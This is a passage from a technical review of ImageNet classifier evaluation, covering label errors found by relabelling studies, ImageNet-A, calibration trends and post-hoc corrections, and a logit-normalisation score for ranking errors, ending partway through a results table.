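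The share of severe failures falls as top-1 accuracy rises. For images of man-made objects, it falls about three times as fast above roughly 80% accuracy as below. The program accounts for up to 95% of top-1 errors and 85% of multi-label errors for the best classifiers. Missing labels cause up to 60% of top-1 errors. Models with more pretraining data tend to have fewer severe failures at the same multi-label accuracy.

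The expert audit, by contrast, found no significant change in severity, but it compared only two classifiers, 1.4 points apart, while the 962 models range from AlexNet to some of the best available. The two studies also define severity differently. The program treats every fine-grained error as minor, whereas 36 of the 68 major mistakes in ImageNet-M are fine-grained. The automated result therefore shows that accurate classifiers' errors are more often close to a correct answer or otherwise explainable, though some of them would still look obviously wrong to a person.

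### New labels in 2026

Both audits checked only predictions that disagreed with the accepted labels. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody reviews an image if the classifier gives the same wrong answer as the label. Finding these cases requires relabelling every image.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes and drew a box around each object that stood out at first viewing. They could see suggestions from several models. By the new labels, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of images show more than one class, and 3.8% show none of the thousand classes. An earlier relabelling of 625 classes, reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), put the share of images showing none of the thousand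 classes at about 5%.

The new labels raise the accuracy of EVA-02, the most accurate classifier in the comparison, only from 91.33% to 91.38%. In the expert audit, by contrast, better labels removed many errors. The table shows where EVA-02's errors fall under the new labels, with counts calculated from the published accuracies.

| Image content | Images | EVA-02 accuracy, new labels | Errors, new labels |
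|---|---|---|---|
| One class, old label correct | 28,685 | 96.9% | 886 |
| Several classes, old label among them | 15,279 | 96.7% | 507 |
| One class, old label wrong | 2,763 | 35.6% | 1,780 |
| Several classes, old label not among them | 1,387 | 29.8% | 974 |
| None of the thousand classes | 1,886 | not scored | not scored |

EVA-02 correctly classifies about 1,400 images whose old labels were wrong, so these all used to count as errors. The same accuracies imply that it repeats the wrong old label on at least 1,370 other images, which used to count as correct. The two effects nearly cancel, so correcting the labels hardly changes accuracy.

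A network trained on ImageNet apparently learns some of the mistakes in its labels. Models that rely less on ImageNet training gain more accuracy from the new labels. For example, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rises from 72.5% to 77.6%.

The number of real errors depends heavily on whose labels one trusts. Greedy Soups has 90.9% top-1 accuracy, but its error rate is 1.4% after the expert review. EVA-02 has a similar top-1 accuracy, but its error rate is 8.6% under the new labels. Two thirds of these errors are on images whose original label the annotators rejected. On the other images, its error rate is 3.2%.

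The new labels may also be wrong. The annotators were not experts on fine distinctions between species, and a second round of checks was still under way when Volkov and colleagues published. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with a full relabelling from 2020. The two sets agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is correct. By the rule used in that comparison, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the 2026 annotators and 15.7% according to the 2020 annotators.

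### What wrong labels do to measured error detection

A confidence score should be high when a prediction is correct, even if the label is wrong. Evaluation against that label then counts the prediction as a confident error, and any change to the score that removes this error would make it a worse measure of whether predictions are actually correct.

Suppose a yes-or-no detector flagged exactly the 4,147 EVA-02 predictions that are wrong under the new labels. Judged by the old labels, it would appear to miss about 1,400 errors, so the measured error rate among accepted predictions would be at least 3.2% when the true rate is zero. At least 1,370 of its flags would count as false alarms, and its measured AUROC would be no higher than about 0.82.

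That is below the median of 0.85 that Galil and colleagues measured for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because their classifiers were different, but it suggests that the MSP partly predicts whether the label will agree with the classifier. If an image shows an ox and a barn, for example, the classifier may split the probability between the two classes. This lowers the MSP and makes the classifier's answer more likely to differ from the single label. When they differ, the low MSP improves the test result, although either answer would be correct. Label noise is also a term in a theoretical bound on how well any score can rank errors.

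Wrong labels are likely to account for a larger share of the remaining errors as accuracy rises. Guo found that a ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the validation images, and that 28% of these have a wrong label. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers in Guo's main group get wrong, 61% of those with a clear annotation have a wrong label. Only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 models recognises. The preprint has a single author, who has not yet released the code, but the labels come from independent annotators.

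CIFAR-10 provides some evidence from much more accurate classifiers. About 0.8% of its test labels differ from the most common answer among about fifty people. Guo found that 5.0% to 6.5% of the errors made by classifiers with 92% to 94.5% accuracy fall on mislabelled images. The best classifier errs on only 0.8% of the test set, so it makes about as many errors as there are wrong labels. If it disagrees with about half of those labels, as the median classifier does, roughly half its errors are label errors. The same could happen on ImageNet at 99% accuracy, but that is an extrapolation.

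### Are the remaining errors harder to flag?

Neither audit reports confidence by type of error, so neither can show that the remaining errors are harder to detect. The expert panel saw the softmax score of every prediction it reviewed, but its results do not break the scores down by category or severity. Peychev and colleagues released code that runs their 962 models, so adding such a breakdown should be fairly easy.

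The types of the remaining errors allow only guesses about how easy those errors are to flag. A classifier that confuses two dog breeds may divide its probability between them, which would lower the MSP and make the error easier to flag. A spurious correlation might instead produce a confident error, because the surroundings all suggest the same wrong class. Fine-grained errors dominate among accurate classifiers, so the remaining errors could even be easier to flag on average. Galil and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between accuracy and AUROC, which gives no sign of a strong trend in either direction, but their comparison covers all of each classifier's errors together and cannot isolate one type.

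### ImageNet-A: images chosen to cause mistakes

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs chosen to be difficult, from 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes. The set leaves out classes that are easy to confuse, so that any error would be serious.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" built the ImageNet-A test set from photographs on iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. It ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph, and discarded the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. It then limited each pair of confused classes to 15 images, and selected clear pictures of a single class by hand. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photographs to 80.

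Other networks also misclassify most of the selected images. DenseNet-121 has an accuracy of about 2% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually exceed 90% on normal ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. Networks make some of these errors with very high confidence. One labeled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the image shows no pumpkin.

*Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* measures calibration with a variant of expected calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. Its charts show calibration errors of roughly 30% to 65% for networks with at most about 10% accuracy on the natural adversarial examples. The paper also tests selective classification using the maximum softmax probability. For a ResNeXt-101 network with 5.9% accuracy, even the most confident predictions were right no more than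 about a quarter of the time.

These results are now mainly of historical interest and reveal little about calibration in ordinary use. The images were chosen because similar networks got them wrong, so accuracy is close to zero and the calibration error mostly reflects how confident the networks are on these images. Later classifiers do much better on ImageNet-A. Peychev and colleagues found that accuracy on it rises quickly once top-1 accuracy on ImageNet exceeds 80%, although 801 of their 962 models still scored below 30%.

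ImageNet-A remains useful for testing error detectors because most of the errors classifiers make on it seem to be genuine. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 (5.8%) of its 7,500 labels are wrong. In Guo's study, one annotator judged 140 images without seeing any model's answer and found 10% mislabelled, with a 95% range of 5% to 16%. That is about the same rate as in ImageNet, even though ImageNet-A consists of images that classifiers got wrong. Using their program, Peychev and colleagues can explain at most about half of the best models' errors on ImageNet-A, so a larger share are severe failures than on ImageNet.

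## Calibration as ImageNet classifiers became more accurate

Three studies measured how calibration changed as image classifiers became more accurate, with different results. In the 2017 study, the more accurate networks were overconfident, meaning their confidence was higher than their accuracy. In the 2021 study, several new families of networks were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. In the 2025 study, some of the most accurate networks were underconfident, meaning their confidence was lower than their accuracy. The ImageNet classifiers in these studies have at most about 88% top-1 accuracy.

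### Larger networks and overconfidence

Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer LeNet, a design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. LeNet's mean confidence nearly matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its mean confidence was well above its accuracy. The ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet.

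In further experiments on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues changed one property of a network at a time. Adding layers and widening them both raised ECE, even where they reduced the error rate. Batch normalisation, which keeps the activations inside a network on a steady scale during training, also raised ECE. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered ECE, and strengthening it continued to lower ECE well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training loss, but they do not claim that any of these properties causes overconfidence.

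Networks learn by minimising cross-entropy on the training images. Once a large network classifies nearly all of those images correctly, it has little accuracy left to gain on them, but it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the right label from 0.90 to 0.99, for example, cuts the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.010. The network therefore becomes more confident on new images too, including those it gets wrong. In one training run, the predicted probabilities got worse late in training, which raised the loss on test images even as the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

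Guo and colleagues tested only two networks on ImageNet, DenseNet-161 (about 77% accurate) and ResNet-152. Their ECEs were 0.063 and 0.055, but the networks were too similar to show a trend. A third result comes from a much easier dataset, photographs of house numbers, on which a ResNet had 98% accuracy and an ECE of only 0.004. This low ECE mostly reflects how few errors the network made, since it is still about a fifth of the error rate, compared with about a quarter for DenseNet-161 on ImageNet.

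### New families in 2021

Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, asked whether the 2017 pattern still held. They collected measurements for 180 models, and their main comparison covers seven families:

| Family | Design | Main training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | convolutional, from 2012 | ImageNet |
| BiT | large ResNets (convolutional) | large labelled datasets |
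| ResNeXt-WSL | convolutional | billions of social-media hashtags |
| SimCLR | ResNet (convolutional) | images without labels |
| ViT | transformer, which relates all parts of an image to each other | large labelled datasets |
| MLP-Mixer | plain fully connected layers | large labelled datasets |
| CLIP | convolutional or transformer | images paired with text |

ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the two networks from 2017. General over- or underconfidence, which temperature scaling removes, could explain part of such a difference, but the newest designs were still better calibrated after temperature scaling. At a given accuracy, ViT had a lower ECE than BiT, while SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL had higher ones.

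Network size did not explain the differences in calibration between families. Within most families, larger networks had a somewhat higher ECE, as in 2017, but also a lower error rate. For instance, a small ViT had an accuracy of 80.6% and an ECE of 0.010, while a large ViT had an accuracy of 88.2% and an ECE of 0.017. Changing the size of a BiT network moved it along the BiT curve of accuracy against ECE, but never onto the better ViT curve.

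The amount of pretraining did not explain the differences in calibration either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest network had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, and a larger one had 0.027, 0.031 and 0.024. In a separate test that varied the number of training steps and the number of images independently, longer pretraining gave higher accuracy and slightly worse calibration, and more images had no consistent effect on calibration.

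They concluded by elimination that architecture is probably a major influence. This argument leaves a gap, because the families also differ in the loss, the treatment of labels and the ways of altering images during training. The 2025 results make that gap more important.

### Underconfidence in 2025

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six pretrained networks on ImageNet. They class ResNet-50, a ViT and a Swin Transformer as older designs, and ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA as current ones. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. BEiT and EVA are transformers that first learned by filling in hidden parts of images. They used 5,000 validation images to fit corrections and the other 45,000 for testing.

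The current networks made fewer errors but had higher ECEs. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, and the ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. In plots of accuracy against confidence, the current networks' confidence was systematically too low. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every confidence band, its mean confidence was about 77%, because its ECE would then equal its accuracy minus its mean confidence.

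ECE is guaranteed not to exceed the error rate only when a classifier is overconfident. An underconfident classifier with 99% accuracy and a mean confidence of 90% would have an ECE of at least 0.09, compared with an error rate of 0.01.

### Label smoothing and image mixing

A network can become underconfident if its training targets ask for less than full confidence. Label smoothing does this directly. It takes a small share $\alpha$ of the probability away from the true label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

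$$\text{target for the true class} = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad \text{target for each other class} = \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a common choice, and 1,000 classes, the target for the true class is 0.9001. The loss on a training image is lowest at a confidence of about 0.9 and rises above that. Training therefore no longer pushes confidence toward 1, which Guo and colleagues blamed for overconfidence, but it can make the network underconfident instead. A network that reproduced these targets on new images would assign a confidence of 0.9 even to images that it always classifies correctly.

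Image mixing may affect calibration indirectly. Mixup blends two training images, while CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. Both split the label in the same proportion as the images, so a picture that is 70% dog and 30% cat has targets of 0.7 and 0.3. A network trained on many such targets may also make less confident predictions on ordinary, unmixed photographs.

Of these two candidates, only label smoothing was put to a controlled test. Minderer and colleagues trained several copies of one network, EfficientNet-B4, with different amounts of smoothing. More smoothing meant lower confidence. Before correction, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, though the best amount depended on how heavily the test images were corrupted. After temperature scaling, the copy trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. The advice that follows is to train without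 smoothing and correct the confidence afterwards. (Smoothing can also damage the ranking of errors, which temperature scaling may not repair.)

One model family in the same study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident. It was also the only family trained with label smoothing, which Minderer and colleagues offer as a possible explanation. The cause is less clear for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, image augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, but they tested none of them separately because that would have required retraining large networks many times.

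The size of the pretraining dataset alone cannot explain the difference, because the ViT with an ECE of 0.038 and the ConvNeXt with 0.094 both learned from the larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, before training on the usual thousand. Hekler and colleagues also retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. ECE rose with the error rate, as it does in older networks, whereas on ImageNet it had fallen. They take this as a sign that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet comes from training and not from architecture. This evidence is indirect because the dataset and the training procedure changed at the same time.

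### Four ways to correct confidence

Hekler and colleagues applied four corrections to each network, all fitted on the same held-out images. The simplest, temperature scaling, needs a temperature below 1 to correct an underconfident network like ConvNeXt. Mattei and Loureiro's safeguard for small calibration sets forbids such temperatures, so it would leave the network uncorrected.

Ensemble temperature scaling needs only one network, despite its name. It averages the network's temperature-scaled probabilities, its original probabilities, and equal probabilities for all classes.

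$$\pi = w_1\,\text{softmax}(z/T) + w_2\,\text{softmax}(z) + w_3\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

The weights and the temperature are chosen together. The last term limits confidence, so with $w_3 = 0.05$ and 1,000 classes, no prediction can have a confidence above about 0.95.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the correction should never reverse the order of two confidences. It finds the non-decreasing step function that minimises the squared difference between the corrected confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Suppose five predictions with confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 turn out wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The third prediction was wrong although its confidence was higher than that of the second, which was right, so the method pools the two and gives both their average outcome. The corrected confidences are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1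 and 1. Five predictions are too few, and the method fits this small sample so closely that it assigns confidences of 0 and 1. The variant that Hekler and colleagues used pools the data from all classes and keeps the function strictly increasing, so that predictions do not change.

Spline calibration replaces the steps with a smooth curve. It divides the range of probabilities at a few fixed points and fits a cubic polynomial between each pair of neighbouring points. The curve can correct miscalibration that a single temperature cannot, for instance when a network is underconfident in its high-confidence predictions and overconfident in its low-confidence ones.

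Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021, so ConvNeXt went from worse calibrated than the ViT to slightly better. Ensemble temperature scaling added little for the current networks. Isotonic regression and splines had lower ECEs than either form of temperature scaling for all six networks, and the difference mattered most for the Swin Transformer, whose ECE hardly changed with temperature scaling. All four corrections largely preserve the ranking of errors.

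In 2017, isotonic regression had looked much weaker. It reduced DenseNet-161's ECE on ImageNet only from 0.063 to 0.052, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.020. This was probably because Guo and colleagues fitted a separate function for each of the thousand classes. With 25,000 calibration images, each function had only about 25 examples of its own class, whereas a single function for all classes uses the whole calibration set.

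### When correction backfires

A correction fitted on ordinary images can make calibration worse when the images change. Hekler and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. As severity increased, the older networks' ECE rose, while the current networks' ECE fell even though they made more errors.

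Underconfidence explains much of this apparent robustness. On corrupted images, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, so an overconfident network becomes more overconfident, while an underconfident one becomes better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. After temperature scaling removed its initial underconfidence, its ECE rose with corruption severity, as it did for every other model family.

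Underconfidence on ordinary images provides a margin against overconfidence on corrupted ones, and correcting it removes that margin. A hypothetical network might have 86% accuracy and 77% mean confidence on ordinary images, so the correction adds nine percentage points. On badly corrupted images, its accuracy might be 60% and its uncorrected confidence 62%. If the correction still adds nine points, its confidence rises to 71%, which is eleven points too high.

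At the two highest levels of corruption, all four corrections made EVA's calibration worse than no correction, and temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. Correction also raised EVA's ECE under the much milder change to ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure. Correction improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. The older ResNet and ViT improved on both sets because they had been overconfident and correction lowered their confidence.

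The correction did harm compared with leaving the same network uncorrected, but the corrected current networks still had lower ECEs than the corrected older ones, even under severe corruption. Hekler and colleagues therefore recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling, which is reasonable if the images in use resemble the calibration images. If they may differ a lot, the correction needs checking on labelled examples of the different images.

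In a more recent study of medical images, correction helped less on new data but did not make calibration worse. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) applied isotonic regression to nine classifiers of retinal photographs, some of them built on the newer backbones DINOv2 and CLIP. The correction lowered ECE for all nine, on both the internal dataset and one from another source. For one DINOv2 classifier, ECE fell from 0.114 to 0.072 on the internal images and from 0.174 to 0.142 on the external ones. These classifiers are much less accurate than good ImageNet models, and even their corrected ECEs are several times those of ConvNeXt on ImageNet.

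### Does accuracy predict calibration?

The 2025 study describes a trade-off in which current networks are more accurate but less well calibrated. That claim is based on six networks, and a larger comparison of some of the same designs does not support it. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) compared a ConvNeXt with an equally accurate ViT trained with a newer recipe, DeiT3, and found that the ConvNeXt had the lower ECE.

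| Classifier | Measured by | Top-1 accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | Guo and colleagues | about 77% | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| ViT-B/16 | Hekler and colleagues | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Hekler and colleagues | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5% | 0.025 | not reported |
| ViT-B/16 (DeiT3) | Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5% | 0.043 | not reported |

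The two ECE results for ConvNeXt-B differ by a factor of nearly four, although the networks share a design and had similar pretraining. Different confidence bands cannot explain this, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, whichever bands are used. The second ConvNeXt therefore had a mean confidence of at least 83%, while the first had about 77% if it was underconfident throughout. The accuracies also differ slightly, so the two tests probably used different trained weights or prepared the images differently. A reader who knows only that a classifier is a ConvNeXt with about 86% accuracy cannot tell whether its raw confidence is nearly right or far too low.

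Across other sizes of the same two designs, ECE shows a weak upward trend as accuracy increases. As ConvNeXt's accuracy rises from 82.9% to 87.0%, its ECE rises from 0.021 to 0.031. The ViTs' ECE rises from 0.034 to 0.047, then falls to 0.041 for the largest model. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, also found the most accurate convolutional network better calibrated than the most accurate transformer on ordinary ImageNet images, but neither type was consistently better under distribution shift. This weakens the 2021 suggestion that convolution itself is a disadvantage, which was based on older convolutional networks.

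CLIP's calibration can depend heavily on its training data. Minderer and colleagues tested the weights that OpenAI released and found the model well calibrated for its accuracy. Vishniakov and colleagues tested weights that another group had trained on a different collection of 400 million captioned images, and found clear overconfidence, with ECEs of 0.085 and 0.073 at accuracies of about 67%. Larger versions trained on two billion images had accuracies of 75% to 79% and ECEs between 0.017 and 0.031.

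The largest survey found the least clear relation between accuracy and calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured 326 ImageNet models and reports that more accurate ones tend to have lower calibration error, but it does not list accuracy among the properties that correlate significantly with calibration error. The survey combines ECE with a second measure, so its values are much smaller than ordinary ECEs and comparable only with each other. Calibration error varies more than fivefold among three recent networks whose accuracies are within three points of each other: ConvNeXtV2-B has 87% accuracy and an error of 0.0023, EVA02-B has 88% and 0.0039, and Hiera-B has 85% and 0.0130. None of them is better calibrated than ResNet-50, which has 76% accuracy and an error of 0.0021.

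Hesse and colleagues also disagree with the 2021 study about pretraining. In their matched groups, models pretrained on the larger ImageNet had roughly 40% to 45% lower calibration error than models trained only on the usual thousand classes, for both convolutional networks and transformers. The BiT experiments showed no such effect, but they compared networks after temperature scaling. More pretraining data may mainly bring average confidence closer to accuracy, which temperature scaling would do anyway.

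That distinction explains much of the disagreement between 2017 and 2025. A network's average confidence depends on how it was trained, and can be too high or too low at any accuracy measured so far. Scaling by a single temperature removes most of the calibration error. In the table, the remaining ECE is about 0.02 for classifiers between 77% and 86% accuracy, with no clear trend. This remaining ECE has not shrunk relative to the error rate. It equals about 9% of the error rate for DenseNet-161 and 12% for ConvNeXt.

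Differences of this size are also close to the limit of what ECE can resolve. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for BiT networks after temperature scaling and found a nearly linear relationship, but its direction depended on the number of confidence bands. More accurate networks looked better calibrated with one choice of bands and worse with another. The corrected values therefore do not show whether calibration improves with accuracy, and extrapolating either trend to a classifier with 95% or 99% accuracy on ImageNet would be guesswork.

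Such small differences rarely matter to a user choosing between two networks. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks using a fixed penalty for declining to answer and a higher penalty for a wrong answer. The larger network had an error rate 8 points lower and an ECE 0.009 higher. It incurred a lower overall penalty as long as the user declined no more than about 70% of the images.

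## Accurate classifiers that rank their own errors badly, and a repair

Some of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers are worse at ranking their own errors than much weaker ones. A small change to how they compute confidence from logits largely fixes this without retraining, which suggests that most of the problem comes from that calculation. The evidence comes from classifiers with 57% to 89% top-1 accuracy.

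### A survey of 523 classifiers

Galil and colleagues evaluated 523 pretrained networks from two public collections, torchvision and timm, on ImageNet, using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the confidence score. To measure the effect of a training method, they compared pairs of networks that had the same architecture and differed only in that method.

The best network was a vision transformer (ViT). Its answers are 99% accurate when it answers only the 47% of images on which it is most confident, and 95% accurate when it answers the most confident 80%. Only ViTs reached 99% accuracy while answering more than 30% of the images.

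Architecture alone does not explain this, because ViTs trained with other recipes did clearly worse. Nor does more training data, since one of the successful recipes used no pretraining. Plex L is a modified ViT that its developers trained on four billion images, partly to get good uncertainty estimates, and its AUROC is 0.877. ViT-L/16-384, which is smaller and was trained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet, has an AUROC of 0.885.

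Galil and colleagues compared the recipes and found one setting that separated the good ones from the rest, the number of images per training step. The good recipes all used 4,096, and the others used 2,048 or fewer. The researchers doubt that a factor of two could explain such a large gap, and they do not settle on a cause.

Accuracy and AUROC are almost uncorrelated across the whole survey. Within a family of similar networks, however, the correlation is often strong, and it is positive in some families and negative in others.

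| Family | Networks | Rank correlation of accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, successful recipes | 31 | 0.84 |
| ViT, other recipes | 26 | 0.23 |
| XCiT (a transformer variant) | 28 | −0.68 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 |
| NFNet (convolutional) | 13 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 50 | −0.16 |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 33 | −0.28 |
| EfficientNet-V2 (convolutional) | 15 | −0.70 |

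Replacing a ViT from the first row with a more accurate one usually improves the ranking of errors too, whereas the same change with an ordinary XCiT or an EfficientNet-V2 usually worsens it. Some smaller families have correlations close to 1 or −1, but these are computed from as few as four networks and mean little.

### Learning from another network

The two XCiT rows differ only in distillation, a training method in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Of the training methods that Galil and colleagues compared, distillation gave the largest improvements in both AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE), and it almost always improved AUROC. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet slightly lowered AUROC in matched pairs.

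Distillation improved students' confidence scores even when the teacher was much worse than the student at both ranking and calibration. In one group of experiments, the student was a copy of the teacher with parts removed, trained to imitate the full network. These pruned networks had better confidence scores than the originals, while pruning without distillation brought no improvement. A separate teacher still seems preferable, because it tended to improve both ranking and calibration, while self-distillation tended to improve only one of them.

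The reason distillation helps is unknown. One guess is that a teacher's probabilities carry information about difficulty. A teacher may give 0.98 to an obvious fire engine and split its probability between two breeds for a blurred dog, whereas the ordinary label is equally certain for both images. Teachers with poor scores also help, which counts slightly against this explanation because their probabilities should be a poor guide to difficulty.

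### An accurate classifier with a bad score

EfficientNet-V2-XL, the network whose selective risk never falls below 5%, has 85.6% accuracy and the lowest AUROC in the survey, about 0.77. At low coverage, rejecting more images raises its risk, because its most confident predictions are wrong more often than slightly less confident ones.

A user who needs an error rate of at most 2% therefore cannot use this classifier with its MSP. ViT-B/32-SAM, with an accuracy of only 73.7%, can meet that limit on 36.2% of the images, and ViT-L/16-384, with an accuracy of 87.1%, can meet it on 61.9%.

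Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, asked whether a network like this lacks the information to find its errors or whether the MSP fails to use it. They left the trained networks unchanged and looked for a better score that needs only the logits. With the best one, EfficientNet-V2-XL reaches an error rate of 2% at 55.3% coverage. The predictions and labels are the same as before, so mislabelled images cannot explain why the error rate stayed above 5% with the MSP.

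### The repair, step by step

The new score is the largest logit after a normalisation:

$$s(x) = \frac{\max_k\,(z_k - \mu)}{\left(\sum_{k} |z_k - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} z_k$$

1. **Centre the logits.** Subtract their mean $\mu$ from each. Adding the same number to all logits does not change the softmax, so training can leave the mean anywhere, and the division in the third step would be sensitive to it. In most networks the mean is already near zero, but a few benefit clearly from this step.
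2. **Compute the p-norm.** Raise the absolute value of each centred logit to the power $p$, add the results and take the $p$-th root. With $p = 2$ this is the ordinary length of the vector.
3. **Divide the largest centred logit by the norm.** The result lies between 0 and 1, but it is not a probability.
4. **Choose $p$.** Try the whole numbers from 0 to 10 on labelled images that the network did not train on, and keep the one with the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). If none does better than the MSP, keep the MSP.

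The largest logit remains the largest, so the predictions and accuracy don't change. The method also works for a user who sees only the output probabilities, because their logarithms equal the logits up to a constant, which centring removes.

Suppose a classifier with six classes produces these logits for two images:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 7, 5, −1, −1, −2, −2 | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
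| Mean | 1 | 0.5 |
| Centred logits | 6, 4, −2, −2, −3, −3 | 2.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.801 |
| p-norm with p = 4 | 6.464 | 2.505 |
| New score | 0.928 | 0.998 |

For image A, the fourth powers are 1,296, 256, 16, 16, 81 and 81, which add up to 1,746. The fourth root of 1,746 is 6.464, and 6 divided by 6.464 is 0.928. The prediction for A is more trustworthy than the prediction for B according to MSP, but less trustworthy according to the new score.

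The two images involve different kinds of doubt. For A, nearly all the remaining probability (0.119) belongs to one serious rival. For B, about 0.04 goes to each of the five other classes, and none of them stands out. The MSP looks only at the total. The new score reacts mainly to the rival, which becomes clear if the formula is rewritten for centred logits sorted from largest to smallest:

$$s(x) = \left(1 + \left|\frac{z_2}{z_1}\right|^p + \left|\frac{z_3}{z_1}\right|^p + \dots + \left|\frac{z_K}{z_1}\right|^p\right)^{-1/p}$$

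Only the ratios to the largest logit matter, and a high $p$ shrinks small ratios almost to zero. The effect is larger with a thousand classes than with six. If 998 classes each have a centred logit one tenth as large as the top one, they add 9.98 to the sum when $p$ is 2, but only 0.01 when $p$ is 5.

The formula does not guarantee that B is more likely than A to be correct. For some networks, spreading probability thinly over many classes may be justified. The fourth step uses the labelled images to check whether the new order is better for a given network.

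### Why the lowest logits do harm

Cattelan and Silva found that dividing the logits by their norm helped most in networks that rarely gave a prediction a confidence above 0.999. Networks that did so often mostly had a good MSP ranking already. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought overconfidence was the problem and that dividing by the norm would lower the confidence of predictions with inflated logits.

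They now suspect a kind of underconfidence in which a network gives too much probability to classes it has effectively ruled out. That probability lowers the MSP but is only weakly related to whether the answer is right. With the logits of EfficientNet-B3 (82.0% accuracy), the classes ranked 100th or lower together weigh twice as much as the runner-up in the sum that determines the MSP, but about 2% as much as the runner-up in the new score.

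Other scores that depend mainly on the top few logits help for the same reason. The simplest is the margin, the largest logit minus the second largest, which needs no tuning. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the margin raises AUROC from 0.773 to 0.860, compared with 0.874 for the normalised logit. A low softmax temperature, chosen to minimise AURC, works about as well as the margin. Removing the softmax is not enough by itself, since the largest logit without normalisation has an AUROC of only 0.635.

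### Results for 84 classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tested more than 20 scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers. They used 5,000 validation images to choose settings such as $p$, measured the results on the other 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits.

To compare classifiers of different accuracy, they divided excess AURC by the excess AURC of a random score, whose AURC equals the error rate:

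$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC of a perfect ranking}}{\text{error rate} - \text{AURC of a perfect ranking}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. For the ten predictions in the opening example, which have an AURC of 0.153, the value is 0.122/0.169, or 0.72. This normalization removes the flaw that Galil and colleagues found in excess AURC, because two classifiers whose confidence scores rank predictions randomly both get 1, whatever their accuracy.

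The table lists results for eight of the classifiers. The AUROC of the last one comes from the survey of 523 classifiers.

| Classifier | Top-1 accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, repaired | Normalised AURC, MSP | Normalised AURC, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.849 | no gain | 0.223 | no gain |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 0.866 | no gain | 0.184 | no gain |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.212 | 0.176 |
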